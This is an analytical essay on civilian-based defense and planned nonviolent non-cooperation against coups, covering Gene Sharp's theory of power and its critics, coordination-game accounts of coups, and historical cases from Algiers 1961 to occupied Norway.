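# Civilian-based defense and planned non-cooperation against coups

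## What is civilian-based defense, and how does a coup take hold?

Civilian-based defense is a policy under which a country's people and institutions prepare to defeat a coup or an invasion without violence, by refusing to recognize the attackers as a government or to work for them. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent his career studying nonviolent struggle, is mainly responsible for the idea's present form. In *Civilian-Based Defense*, Sharp (1990) explains the name as defense by civilians, rather than soldiers, using civilian means of struggle. Europeans usually call it civilian defense or social defense.

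Civilian-based defense is, by definition, prepared in advance. People have resisted several coups and occupations with improvised strikes and disobedience. *Self-Reliant Defense Without Bankruptcy or War* (Sharp, 1992) recounts five such struggles but says none of them was civilian-based defense, because nobody had planned or trained for them. The best-known cases are therefore direct evidence about non-cooperation, but only indirect evidence about how it would work as a prepared policy.

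Non-cooperation is the deliberate refusal to obey, work for, supply or assist a ruler. For example, when Wolfgang Kapp's followers seized Berlin in 1920, typists refused to type his proclamations. Legitimacy is acceptance by others that a person or group has the right to rule. It depends on what people believe, so they may still regard a president who has fled the capital as the rightful ruler, rather than the general occupying the presidential palace.

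A coup is a rapid, illegal seizure of control of the state by a small group that uses or threatens force. *The Anti-Coup* (2003), Sharp and Jenkins's manual on how civilians can defeat coups, opens with a similar definition. Soldiers carry out most coups, alone or with politicians, police or an intelligence service, though a disciplined party with its own paramilitaries can also carry one out. In a self-coup, a president or prime minister already in office falsely claims an emergency and suspends constitutional limits to keep or extend power. The word translates the Spanish *autogolpe*, a label for Latin American cases of the early 1990s. Sharp and Jenkins exempt a leader who uses emergency powers in a genuine crisis and quickly gives them back. This test is reasonable, but nobody can apply it on the first day because it depends on what the leader does later.

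Political scientists who compile coup datasets define coups differently. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions used in earlier datasets. Some limit perpetrators to the regular armed forces, others include cliques and factions of any kind, and one includes the executive. Most require force or the threat of it, while another allows for negligible violence. A definition that requires soldiers to act against the chief executive excludes self-coups, so success rates based on it have little bearing on self-coups.

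### From conspiracy to consolidation

The revolt of French officers in Algiers in April 1961 followed the usual order of events in a coup. President Charles de Gaulle had indicated that he would give up trying to keep Algeria French, and part of the army there meant to stop him. According to Sharp, four colonels organized the conspiracy and announced it under the names of four recently retired generals. Conspirators need secrecy because they are few and their plan depends on speed. They control one section of the state, perhaps a few regiments, and intend to use it against the other sections before those can react.

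The plotters then usually seize senior officials, government offices, military and police headquarters, and the control centers for communications and transport. On the night of April 21–22, a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion took the city of Algiers, other units took key points nearby, and the rebels arrested at least three loyal generals, including the commander-in-chief. Sharp and Jenkins write that successful coups take forty-eight hours at most. This must refer to the first seizure, since they also describe a struggle for control that can last days or weeks.

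Once the group holds the buildings, it claims authority. On April 22 the Algiers rebels declared a state of siege, announced that they were taking all powers of civil government, and promised to break any resistance. They also took over the newspapers and the radio. Coup leaders commonly appeal for "national unity" and ask for time to prove their good intentions. They have no legal title to office, so they seek endorsements from influential people, such as religious leaders, respected politicians, former officials or a royal family.

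Consolidation is the period in which coup leaders turn control of buildings into control of the state and society. They normally want the civil service, the police and local government to keep working under new orders, and once those bodies obey, the leaders can use them against everybody else. Other parts of the state often capitulate without a contest. Sharp and Jenkins give several reasons for this: the forces behind the coup look overwhelming, officials have little attachment to the old government or quietly favor the new one, or they feel helpless and do not know what else to do. People outside government may also oppose the coup but stay silent because they do not know what to do.

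The Algiers rebels never got past this stage. Conscripts stayed in their barracks, officials hid documents, and the parachutists left the city on the night of April 25–26. The case is a favorable example for the theory because the rebels had taken a provincial capital, while the legal government was still in Paris and had its own transmitters.

Sharp and Jenkins build their proposal on the interval between a coup's initial seizure and its consolidation. Soldiers who occupy a school do not control education unless teachers and pupils cooperate. They cannot use a railroad yard if the workers refuse to run the trains, and occupying the parliament building does not give them control over its members. Even where nobody resists, bringing all these people under command takes time and effort, and a defense can use that time. Defenders need to withhold acceptance and everyday work rather than hold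 the buildings, on the theory that a ruler has only the power other people supply. Sharp and Jenkins are wary of human barricades for the same reason. If a crowd stakes everything on protecting the parliament building and loses, the public may conclude that parliament itself has ceased to exist.

The gap's existence is hard to dispute, but it is less clear that refusal can keep it open. In one of Sharp's own examples, the old Russian bureaucracy obstructed the Bolsheviks after their coup of October 1917, and in March 1922 Lenin was still complaining to a party congress that Communists "scatter orders right and left" with results quite different from what they wanted. But Lenin was still head of the government, and his party ruled for almost seventy more years. An uncooperative civil service can spoil a regime's policies for a long time without bringing it down.

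Sharp and Jenkins say coups are most likely where unions, parties, religious bodies and other independent institutions are weak compared with the army. This is also a problem for civilian-based defense, which would have to rely on those same institutions. Norway and Switzerland, where Sharp and Jenkins consider an internal coup unthinkable, could probably mount such a defense well but have little need of it. They reply that many populations submitted because they knew of no alternative except a civil war they would lose, and that planning and training can change this. The reply is persuasive where people don't know of other ways to resist, but less so where institutions are weak, because a country with few unions has few to train in organizing strikes.

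### Where the idea came from

The idea behind the policy appeared as early as 1548, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant "has only two eyes, has but two hands, one body", and that everything else he uses against his subjects comes from them. La Boétie argued that if they gave him nothing and did not obey, he would lose his power without anyone having to fight him. He was writing about tyranny at home and drew up no plan for defending a country.

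The first such proposal may be in essays on "passive resistance" that the social activist Elihu Burritt wrote in 1852, according to Keyes's short history of the idea, *Nonviolent Common Defense*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell worked out a fuller one in *War and Non-Resistance* (1915). He imagined that England had disbanded its army and navy after a generation of instruction in passive resistance, and that Germany then invaded. The Germans would at first keep English officials in their posts, because a large modern state is complicated to manage. The officials would refuse to pass on any German order, so the invaders would have to dismiss them all, down to "the humblest postman", and create a new administration from nothing. Dockers would strike if German customs officers appeared at the ports, and railwaymen would strike if the Germans took over the railways.

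Russell conceded that the invader could still extort tribute by threatening the food supply. He thought wholesale brutality "out of the question" where there had been no fighting. That assumption looks much weaker after the occupations of the 1940s.

Mohandas Gandhi used the withdrawal of obedience on a large scale in his campaigns against British rule in India. According to Keyes, he began to see its use for national defense only in 1931, when he recommended it to Switzerland. He later urged it on Abyssinia, Czechoslovakia and Britain. His own Congress Party rejected it in 1939 and 1940.

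Nuclear weapons gave the proposal a new audience. Stephen King-Hall, a former British naval commander and a firm anticommunist, argued in *Defence in the Nuclear Age* (1958) for trained nonviolent resistance as an alternative to the nuclear deterrent. He wanted his readers to break through what he called the "thought barrier" and accept that nuclear war would be unlike any earlier war. In 1967 the British scholar Adam Roberts edited *The Strategy of Civilian Defence*, a collection that treated the subject as a problem of strategy and studied past cases such as German resistance to the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923. When Warsaw Pact armies invaded Czechoslovakia the next year, people there improvised the kind of resistance the book discussed. Moscow still got the compliant government it wanted, but it took eight months. Roberts (1975) then applied the idea to coups in an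 article on Kapp's attempt in Berlin and the Algiers revolt. Sharp and Jenkins take their account of Algiers from that article.

Sharp's *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) set out the general theory and a catalogue of methods. His *Making Europe Unconquerable* (1985) applied them to the defense of Europe, and the 1990 book extended the argument to countries anywhere. By then, governments had shown some interest. In 1986 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously to add nonmilitary resistance to the country's total defense, a national policy that combines armed forces, civil institutions and citizens in one plan. Austria, Switzerland and Yugoslavia also gave similar resistance a small place in their plans at various times, but all four countries kept their armies. Alex Schmid, who studied the idea at Leiden in the 1980s as a response to a Soviet attack, was skeptical of it but reached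 much the same position, concluding that it could supplement military defense and nuclear deterrence but could not replace them.

The Baltic governments drew on this literature in 1991 when they feared a Soviet takeover. The 2003 manual covers coups and mostly leaves out foreign armies.

### How defense against a coup differs from defense against an invasion

Sharp treats coups and invasions as two forms of one problem, since both are unconstitutional seizures of the state and society. But an army is of limited help against a coup, because it may be the attacker, and if it splits, a military response means civil war. He therefore suggests that countries with large armed forces could keep them for foreign aggressors and reserve civilian-based defense for coups.

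Defending against a coup is in some respects easier than defending against a foreign invasion. The soldiers usually speak the defenders' language, so the defenders can appeal to them directly through leaflets, broadcasts and conversation. In a speech on April 23, 1961, de Gaulle forbade every soldier to carry out the rebels' orders, and conscripts in Algeria heard him on their transistor radios.

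That speech also shows why it helps to have a legal government to rally to. Soldiers and clerks who disobey a coup leader on the lawful president's orders can see themselves as obeying legitimate authority. The German government that fled Berlin in 1920 used this when it proclaimed that citizens owed obedience only to it. An invaded country can also have such a government, but its leaders are easy to capture, as happened in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Coup leaders may kill the lawful leaders, which is why Sharp and Jenkins want a line of succession several names long. In a self-coup, the lawful head of government is the attacker, so resisters have to rally to the legislature, the courts or the constitution instead.

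A coup becomes harder to defeat as time passes. Resistance in the Ruhr lasted from January to September 1923, and the Czechoslovak reformers held on from August 1968 until April 1969, but Kapp's coup was over in five days. Sharp and Jenkins judge that a coup is generally weakest in its first hours and days, and that after a few weeks its leaders will probably have won some acceptance and control. The defenders then face an established dictatorship, and total non-cooperation would starve their own society before it starved the regime. They are left with selective resistance, a long-term refusal to cooperate at a few crucial points.

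The society may also be divided, which is perhaps the largest difference. Russell could assume an aim "desired unanimously by the whole nation" because almost nobody in England wanted to be governed from Berlin. Coup leaders are compatriots and often have supporters. French civilians in Algeria, including the Algiers police, at first supported the generals. Some coups deserve support. Brian Martin, a scholar of nonviolent action, points out in *Anti-Coup* (2010), in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, that the Portuguese coup of 1974 ended fascist rule and led to free elections.

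Martin also describes a "constitutional coup", in which the perpetrators use legal procedures and keep force in the background. Indira Gandhi's declaration of a state of emergency in India in 1975 operated in many respects like a coup, although the leadership did not change. Citizens in such a case may disagree about whether there is anything to resist, and those who have taken power usually control the media citizens would use to debate it.

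A divided society also weakens the defense by making officials who refuse to cooperate easier to replace. Russell's Germans had to bring their administrators from Germany, but coup leaders can look for replacements among their own supporters, some of whom will already work in the ministries and know how to run them.

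## Why would refusing to obey stop a coup?

The idea that refusal can defeat a coup comes from a theory of political power that Sharp set out in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action*. He divides a society into rulers, who command the state, and subjects, who are everyone else. Like La Boétie, he holds that rulers have only the power their subjects supply. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of this power. In a coup, different people could withhold each of them.

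| Source of power | What it consists of | Who might withhold it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Belief that the ruler has a right to command | Judges, legislators, religious leaders, citizens |
| Human resources | The number of people who obey or help, and their organizations | Civil servants, union members |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people know how to do | Engineers, bank staff, air traffic controllers |
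| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, a common faith or ideology | Clergy, teachers, journalists |
| Material resources | Property, money, transport, communications | Central bankers, railway workers, taxpayers |
| Sanctions | Punishments for use against subjects or other rulers | Soldiers, police, prison guards |

A coup group starts with its own soldiers and needs nearly everything else from people who have not joined.

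Those soldiers might force everyone else to work, but Sharp answers that somebody has to carry out the punishments, and that something other than punishment must hold the ruling group together. Punishment also works only if people fear it and go back to obeying, because shooting a train driver who refuses to work still leaves the train without a driver. Sharp adds that rulers need more than grudging compliance, and that the more closely they want to control a society, the more help they need.

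Most people obey most of the time. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) summarizes the reasons Sharp gave: habit, fear of sanctions, moral obligation, self-interest, psychological identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of self-confidence. A coup weakens some of these and leaves others intact. Few people feel morally obliged to obey a colonel they had never heard of the day before. But a tax clerk processes returns out of habit and for the salary, whoever is president, and after a coup that work serves the colonel.

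To stop a coup, Sharp argues, refusal has to be widespread and continue after the punishments begin. Organized groups have to carry it out, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated people one by one. If people can keep it up, he writes, "the end of the regime is in sight". These conditions are hard to meet, and a population that meets them has already done most of what is needed to defeat a coup. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what defenders should aim for than for predicting whether they will succeed.

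### Structures that individual consent does not explain

Brian Martin is sympathetic to Sharp but thinks the theory makes withdrawing consent look too much like a personal decision. Capitalism, bureaucracy and patriarchy are structures, or self-sustaining patterns of dealings among people, and they limit what anyone can do alone. In Martin's example, factory employees could in principle leave and start production somewhere else, but they would need someone else's property, the police would evict them, and the company would hire new workers. Strikers against an oppressive ruler face similar obstacles. Differences in status, wages, gender and ethnicity divide them, and the press may be hostile. Some owe the regime favors or have taken part in its corruption.

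Martin also argues that the division into rulers and subjects fits many institutions badly. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so a department head who refuses a junta's order still has staff waiting for instructions. Independent organizations do not always oppose the state either. Many trade unions, which grew out of workers' struggles, later helped suppress wildcat strikes by their own members. During a coup, a union's leaders could likewise suppress their members' strikes in return for recognition by the new government.

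In his 1990 essay, Sharp argues that a society's ability to control its rulers depends on how many independent groups it has, how strong they are, and which sources of power they control. But the essay gives no way to predict which side a particular group will take.

This objection is weaker when the theory is applied to coups than when it is put to other uses. Martin says that the consent theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor, and a general who has just arrested the president is one. A self-coup by an elected president with a large following is a harder case. Martin also points to Iran, where mostly nonviolent methods won the revolution of 1978–79, but the new rulers inherited the Shah's bureaucracy and armed forces and soon built a repressive state. Defenders against a coup face less of this risk, since they normally want to restore a government rather than create a new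 one.

Martin ends by defending Sharp, arguing that activists can use a simple theory and that experienced ones already understand their local structures, whereas structural theories often lead to "paralysis of analysis". This is a good defense for a campaign that can choose when to act. But people facing a coup have only hours, so somebody would have to work out beforehand which unions would strike and which ministries would give in.

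Kate McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, rejects the theory more completely. She applies it to relations between men and women, drawing on the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that the social-contract tradition never treated women as full individuals capable of consenting. If Sharp's idea of consent belongs to that tradition, as McGuinness thinks, women have no consent to withdraw. She also argues that people who care for dependents cannot threaten to stop, because that would harm the people they look after.

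Her point about care applies to coups, because nurses and water engineers who stop work hurt their neighbors before they hurt a junta. When a group of peace researchers discussed the article with her, Bob Overy replied that people have made such sacrifices anyway. Gandhi asked Indian nationalists to take their children out of the schools, and many did, although some of those children later blamed him and never recovered. McGuinness told the same meeting that she now thought she had taken too little account of women's capacity for resistance and should have given Sharp more benefit of the doubt.

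Part of the dispute is about the word "consent". Sharp applies it even to people who submit out of terror, so his claim that rulers depend on consent amounts to saying that they depend on obedience. Michael Randle, another member of the group, thought McGuinness had overstated the role of consent in Sharp's work compared with cooperation and compliance. Martin later suggested in *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, 2010) that "resistance" might have been a better term than "withdrawing consent", since "consent" can seem to blame people for their own oppression. Civilian-based defense needs only the weaker claim that rulers depend on obedience. A coup leader who wants the trains to run does not care whether the drivers work out of loyalty, fear or the need for wages, though their reasons matter to anyone trying to persuade them to stop.

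### Rulers who do not need the people they oppress

A ruler who wants nothing from the people he oppresses is a more serious problem for the theory. McGuinness takes this objection from Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer, who described two such situations in 1975. In the first, a ruler wants only land or resources, and can kill or expel the few people who live there. In the second, an occupier has enough manpower to hold a population down without its help. Their example was wartime Norway, which had one occupying soldier for every ten inhabitants. Howard Clark, a member of the discussion group, put Kosovo in the same category. Albanians made up about 90 percent of the population there and refused to cooperate with their Serbian rulers, but the rulers did not need their cooperation.

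Coup leaders rarely have that kind of manpower. In a country of 50 million people, the Norwegian ratio would require five million soldiers. They also usually want to govern the population rather than remove it. But a junta funded by oil revenue can survive while much of the country refuses to work, and one that regards a minority as the enemy may be pleased when members of that minority leave the civil service.

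Martin replies in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace that even the most ruthless rulers need police, soldiers, prison guards and executioners, along with people to feed, clothe and arm them. He had already given a similar answer to the Dutch writer Koen Koch, who argued that modern states have concentrated so many sources of power in their own machinery that losing popular support would have little effect. Martin responded that this machinery consists of people whose consent also counts. Automation could weaken that answer. McGuinness accepts that rulers need somebody, but points out that the people they depend on are their own supporters. The victims would benefit if the soldiers refused to obey, but they cannot directly make them refuse.

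The peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a way around this in a 1989 chapter on the "great chain of nonviolence". When the social and psychological distance between oppressor and oppressed is too great for a direct appeal to work, the oppressed should look for people closer to the oppressor who will intercede for them. Ralph Summy, a scholar of nonviolence, added that a ruler can be as ruthless toward people he needs nothing from as toward people he considers subhuman. The intermediaries therefore have to be people who sympathize with the victims and whom the ruler needs.

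Summy's clearest example is the American civil rights movement. Black Southerners had little influence over the white officials who governed them, but their protests moved Black and liberal white Northerners. These Northerners had influence with the national leadership, which then put pressure on the South. In another of Summy's examples, prisoners at the Soviet labor camp of Vorkuta went on strike in 1953, and sympathetic Russian guards slipped them supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The authorities broke this link by replacing the guards with soldiers who did not speak Russian, and the strike eventually collapsed.

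In a coup, a chain of influence might run from the public to the families of conscripts, then to the conscripts and their officers. The chain is short where the army recruits from the whole population, as the French army in Algeria did, and much longer where the officers come from one region or ethnic group, or live apart from civilians. In either case, the defense depends on defection, which means that soldiers, police or officials a ruler relies on stop obeying.

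### Coups as coordination games

Sharp explains obedience mainly by how people regard the ruler and what they fear from him. During a coup, officers must also consider one another. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded that a coup attempt is a coordination game. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, quotes his definition of such a game as one where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Each person's choice therefore depends on what he believes the others will do.

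Singh argues that coups are decided by what officers expect other officers to do, rather than by firepower or popularity. Officers want to avoid both starting a civil war and ending up on the losing side. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, they find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress has a chance, and choosing wrongly is extremely dangerous. So a colonel may join a coup he dislikes if he thinks everyone else is joining, or hold back from one he likes if he thinks it is failing. Singh was arguing against two other views of coups. One treats them as battles, which the stronger or more skillful side wins. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* associates this view with Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. The other treats them as elections, which the side with more support wins.

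Coup leaders therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already gone over. If enough of them believe it, it becomes true. This would explain why plotters are so eager to take radio stations, and why coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, since a general can more credibly claim to speak for the army than a sergeant. But the link with rank is not decisive evidence, because generals also command more troops, so the battle view would predict the same pattern. The interviews are more direct evidence of what officers were thinking, although people who joined the winning side may prefer to remember themselves as prudent.

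If Singh is right, public refusal has to influence officers in the first hours, before they choose a side. Sharp emphasizes depriving a regime of resources such as money and transport, but a strike that does this may take days or weeks to hurt the regime, and by then the officers may have chosen. Public refusal can immediately contradict the plotters' claim that they have already won. A provincial governor who rejects the junta on live television gives every officer watching evidence against that claim, and each of them knows that the others are watching too. De Gaulle's broadcast to the conscripts in Algeria probably worked partly in this way. Secret disobedience, such as hiding files, does not change what officers expect.

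Singh's account also gives less importance to how many people refuse and more to who they are. An early announcement by the head of the central bank or a respected general may do more to stop a coup than a strike by a hundred thousand people a week later. Francesco Capozza's *When Coups Win* goes further. It models a coup as a coordination problem among elites, in which a person's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing. If the model is right, a crowd has no direct effect on the outcome.

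The zero follows from how Capozza defines weight, so the model does not show that crowds are useless. They may still influence the people who do have weight. An officer who expects to have to order his men to shoot thousands of their neighbors has reason to doubt that they will obey, and so to doubt that the coup will last. Capozza also argues that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, and that this is why about half of coups succeed even as attempts become much rarer. A country that made coups harder might therefore see fewer attempts but the same success rate, so the success rate alone may not show whether its defense works.

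Singh's theory mostly concerns the seizure of power, while Sharp's matters more during consolidation. Sharp and Jenkins write that a coup's success depends on non-participants supporting it, staying passive or being unable to act. An officer who stays passive until he sees who is winning helps the plotters take the capital. His passivity is less useful to them a week later, when they need ministries to carry out orders.

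### An official's decision

A simple example, with invented numbers, combines the two accounts. An official must either obey the coup leaders or refuse, and believes the coup will fail with probability *p*. Refusing brings a gain of *b* if the coup fails, perhaps in reputation or promotion, and a loss of *c* if it succeeds, which may be the official's job, freedom or life. Obeying brings a loss of *d* if the coup fails, through disgrace or prosecution, and 0 if it succeeds.

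The expected value of refusing is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected value of obeying is −*pd*. Refusal is the better choice when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*).

Suppose *b* = 1, *c* = 8 and *d* = 1. The threshold is then 8/10, so the official should refuse only if the chance that the coup fails is above 80 percent. A law that punished officials for serving a coup might raise *d* to 7, which would lower the threshold to 8/16, or 50 percent. The coup leaders can push it back up to 80 percent by making threats that raise *c* to 32.

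Announced refusals affect the other side of the inequality by raising *p*. Suppose officials believe that the coup has a 30 percent chance of failing if none of them openly refuses and a 90 percent chance if they all do, rising steadily in between. If *s* is the share who have announced their refusal, then *p* = 0.3 + 0.6*s*. Refusing becomes the better choice once one-third of officials have announced their refusal with the law in place, compared with five-sixths without it. Beyond that point, each new announcement makes refusal more attractive to the officials who remain. Below it, officials who obey give others reason to obey too. For example, an official who sees only a tenth of colleagues refusing puts the chance of failure at 36 percent and obeys.

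The hard part is getting the first third of officials to refuse. When nobody has spoken out, the coup has a 30 percent chance of failing. Even with the law in force, that is too low for an official who cares only about these payoffs, so he waits for others. Some people may begin anyway because they value refusal for its own sake. With the law in force, an official for whom *b* is 12 has a threshold of 8/27, slightly under 30 percent, and will refuse alone. A third of officials could also commit in advance through a union or professional association and announce their refusal together. Acting together may also reduce *c*, because a junta can replace one clerk more easily than a whole ministry. If *c* falls from 8 to 4 while the law keeps *d* at 7, the threshold drops to one-third.

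The formula assumes that one official's choice has no effect on the outcome. That is reasonable for a clerk but not for the commander of the capital's garrison, whose decision may determine whether the coup succeeds. It also assumes that officials must choose openly, when many would rather call in sick and see what happens. Calling in sick may protect an official from both *c* and *d*, but because it doesn't show which side the official is on, it gives nobody else a reason to expect the coup to fail.

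## What does the anti-coup program ask people to do?

If officers and officials act on what they expect others to do, a defense works better when everyone knows beforehand what refusal will involve. Sharp and Jenkins base their program on two principles, denying the coup leaders legitimacy and denying them cooperation. Their program asks that nobody treat the leaders as a government, and that nobody in the state or the population obey or help them. They write that the coup "may die of political starvation" if it is denied both.

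The first principle also rules out negotiating any compromise between the coup leaders and the lawful government. Sharp takes this lesson from Czechoslovakia in 1968, where the leadership refused all cooperation for about a week, then agreed at talks in Moscow to accept the occupying troops' presence, and kept making concessions until it fell. After a coup, he wants the group behind it to dissolve completely, so that no organized part of it can try again. The drawback is that people with no way out have a reason to fight on. Sharp and Jenkins partly address this by advising legislators to set punishments that still encourage a coup's early supporters to change sides.

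### General and organized resistance

General resistance is resistance that people begin without instructions when a trigger announced in advance occurs. Sharp and Jenkins, who credit the idea to Lars Porsholt, suggest triggers such as attempts to abolish the elected legislature, remake the courts, impose a new constitution, restrict speech or religion, or take over independent institutions. Sharp had earlier included censorship and killings. If a junta dissolved parliament, a teacher would know to resist even if the president was in prison and the telephones were dead. Published guidelines also help people recognize forgeries. For example, a message in the president's name telling citizens to attack a barracks would contradict the guidelines.

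Organized resistance is resistance that a recognized leadership calls for. The leaders might be surviving ministers, members of a defense planning body, or representatives of unions, churches and other associations, who may keep their names secret. It suits actions that depend on timing, such as ringing church bells across the country at noon, reading the same statement at every religious service, or stopping work for an hour.

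Triggers help people coordinate because each person knows that everyone else has seen the same signal, but the signal has to be unmistakable. Everyone notices when soldiers close parliament, whereas an effort to control independent institutions might start with a tax inspection at one newspaper. A careful junta could avoid the clearest triggers in its first few weeks, when it is weakest, by leaving parliament "in recess" and the courts open.

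### Instructions by occupation

*The Anti-Coup* mostly asks people to keep doing their jobs under pre-coup law until they are physically removed, and then to continue elsewhere if they can. Legislators should refuse to receive the coup leaders and keep holding sessions, or else call for resistance and disperse to join it. Judges should declare the new rulers illegal and apply only pre-coup law. If that becomes impossible, they should close the courts and leave disputes to underground courts or independent arbiters.

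Under the program, civil servants should carry on with existing policies and ignore new ones, even if their own directors have joined the coup. Bank and treasury staff should refuse the coup leaders money and credit. Transport workers should keep troops off the railways and roads while still moving food. Sharp and Jenkins leave the methods to these workers, since train drivers know better than theorists how to slow a railway down. Journalists and printers should publish banned news in many small editions, and broadcasters should use hidden or foreign transmitters.

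The program asks police officers to keep dealing with ordinary crime but refuse to arrest resisters, and it asks soldiers to refuse to serve the coup at all. Because the penalty for mutiny is often death, Sharp and Jenkins also describe less visible ways to resist. A police officer can warn people that they are about to be arrested and then report that he couldn't find them, and a soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd can aim above it.

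The program asks the public to disobey the coup leaders' decrees, hide supplies the leaders want, film what their troops do, and talk to the soldiers in a friendly way. People can also take down street names and house numbers where this would protect others from arrest. If marching is too dangerous, everyone can stay indoors at an agreed time, which also shows opposition and leaves no crowd for soldiers to shoot at.

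The rule about staying at work has a serious weakness, because people who stay can end up carrying out illegitimate orders, as Norway's police did under German occupation. Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen (2020), in *Navigating troubled waters*, compared the police with teachers and ministry officials. Norwegian police officers had long learned to enforce the law whoever governed, and many thought resigning would only hand the force to Nazis. In August 1943, resistance members in the police asked the central leadership of the resistance whether opponents of Nazism should quit. The leadership told them to stay, accepting that they would carry out illegitimate orders "up to a certain degree". Some did warn Jews of coming arrests. But the force as a whole arrested Norwegian Jews for the occupiers, and Hetland and colleagues argue that the resistance of a minority gave the rest an alibi.

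An instruction to stay at work needs an equally clear list of tasks to refuse, and people have to refuse them together. In December 1940, in German-occupied Norway, the police chief of Kristiansand resigned when the government ordered the police to work closely with the Norwegian Nazi party's paramilitaries, and 61 of his 64 men resigned with him. The authorities removed him, and his men, without a leader, went back to work. This happened under an occupation rather than in a coup, and the Germans had their own police to enforce their orders.

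### Why strikes and barricades have a limited role

Sharp and Jenkins give the general strike a small part, although it is probably the most familiar way to resist a coup. They argue that coup leaders first want control of the political system, and seldom of the economy, so resisters should concentrate on blocking political control. A long strike can also endanger the society it is meant to defend. They normally recommend a strike only briefly at the start, to show that people will resist, or later for a limited purpose, such as protesting a massacre or ending a coup that is already failing.

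The first argument is weaker than the second, because coup leaders can need things they didn't seize power to get. A junta with no economic program still needs electricity and fuel. Zunes (2017), in *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, compared twelve countries and found that general strikes had played an important role in seven. In Mali, Sudan and Egypt, the strikes were part of uprisings against existing dictatorships. In the other four, France, Argentina, Burkina Faso and Bolivia, they were part of resistance to a coup, and those struggles lasted three to sixteen days. The French strike lasted only an hour. Zunes's cases therefore suggest that strikes deserve a larger role than Sharp and Jenkins give them, but do not show that a society can survive a long strike.

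The warning about strike length has some support from Uruguay, where unions answered the coup of June 27, 1973, with a general strike. Ernesto Herrera, a Uruguayan activist and editor, recounts that the union federation announced the end of the strike two weeks later and tens of thousands returned to work under the dictatorship. A strike uses up its participants' savings and food, so coup leaders who can hold out longer than the strikers may win by waiting.

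Sharp and Jenkins are also cautious about guarding buildings. They accept that crowds protected the Lithuanian parliament and the Russian "White House" in 1991, but say this works only if the attackers are unsure of themselves or their troops are unwilling to kill many people. Severe cold also limits how long the same people can stay outside. Zunes agrees that resisters should defend society rather than a particular place, although he found that blockades and contests over public space mattered in several countries.

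If officers decide whether to back a coup by watching one another, a crowd around parliament is more valuable than this advice suggests. It forces somebody to give an order to attack, and if a commander refuses, as one did in Moscow, other officers learn that the coup may be failing. But every officer will also learn if the troops obey. Gathering a crowd is therefore risky, and defenders who do it need a legislature that can meet somewhere else the next morning.

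### Nonviolent discipline and repression

Sharp and Jenkins require resisters to remain nonviolent for practical reasons. They want the coup's soldiers to hesitate, desert or mutiny, and soldiers are unlikely to do so if the resisters are trying to kill them. Violence also helps the coup leaders present themselves as defenders of law and order, and it discourages people who would join a strike but not an armed fight. Rulers sometimes provoke violence because they know it helps them. According to Sharp, when Finns refused to cooperate with the Russian Empire in the early 1900s, the Russian governor-general had the secret police hire agents to commit violence or incite Finns to it, to justify harsher repression.

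Sharp does not treat all destruction of property as violence. He thinks resisters can remove parts from machines or destroy police files if nobody is at risk. He does not extend this to blowing up railways, and he believes deadly sabotage weakened the German resistance in the Ruhr in 1923.

Zunes's twelve cases give only moderate support to a strict rule of nonviolence. He rates nonviolent discipline as high in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012, where resistance failed. Resistance succeeded in Bolivia in 1979 despite some rioting, and in Thailand in 1992 despite some rioting and arson. In Burkina Faso in 2015, loyal army units arrested the coup leaders. Twelve selected cases cannot show how much discipline improves the odds, but they suggest that it does not guarantee success and that some lapses do not prevent it. Sharp and Jenkins's argument about soldiers is still a good reason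 to insist on discipline, since an unarmed population has little to offer frightened conscripts except safety.

They also argue that repression can backfire, a process they call "political jiu-jitsu". When a regime beats or shoots people who neither fight back nor give in, more of the public may join them, foreign governments may object, and the regime's own troops may begin to doubt their orders. The clearest of Sharp's many examples is Prague in November 1989, where riot police beat demonstrators, hundreds of thousands of people then took to the streets, and the hard-line Communists resigned within four weeks.

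Most of Sharp's other examples moved much more slowly. The Sharpeville massacre of 1960 brought boycotts and embargoes on South Africa, but apartheid lasted another three decades. Sharp also listed the June 1989 killings in Beijing, noting that their full consequences were still unknown, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs. These cases show that repression often causes outrage, but not that it causes defeat, and resisters have only days or weeks to stop a coup before it consolidates. The list also leaves out massacres that frightened people into silence. Zunes writes that in Honduras, paramilitaries allied with the new government suppressed the resistance with assassinations and death threats.

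Both outcomes occurred in Norway under the same occupier. In 1942, the German security police arrested about 1,100 teachers who opposed the Nazification of the schools, and deported more than 500 of them to forced labor in the far north. Most eventually signed a statement that they belonged to the new Nazi teachers' union, but the party more or less gave up trying to make them teach its ideology. In August 1943, the Germans arrested nearly 500 police officers, over a tenth of the force, and sent 271 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp. Hetland and colleagues conclude that such shows of force made open refusal seem futile and did much to keep most of the police nominally obedient.

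The teachers had strong professional organizations, shared instructions, and the support of the state church and tens of thousands of parents. The police were divided, and 30 percent of them had joined the Nazi party by January 1941. This suggests that repression is more likely to backfire when its victims already have an organization that others can support. Sharp and Jenkins are right to tell defenders not to base their strategy on repression backfiring.

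### If the coup survives the first weeks

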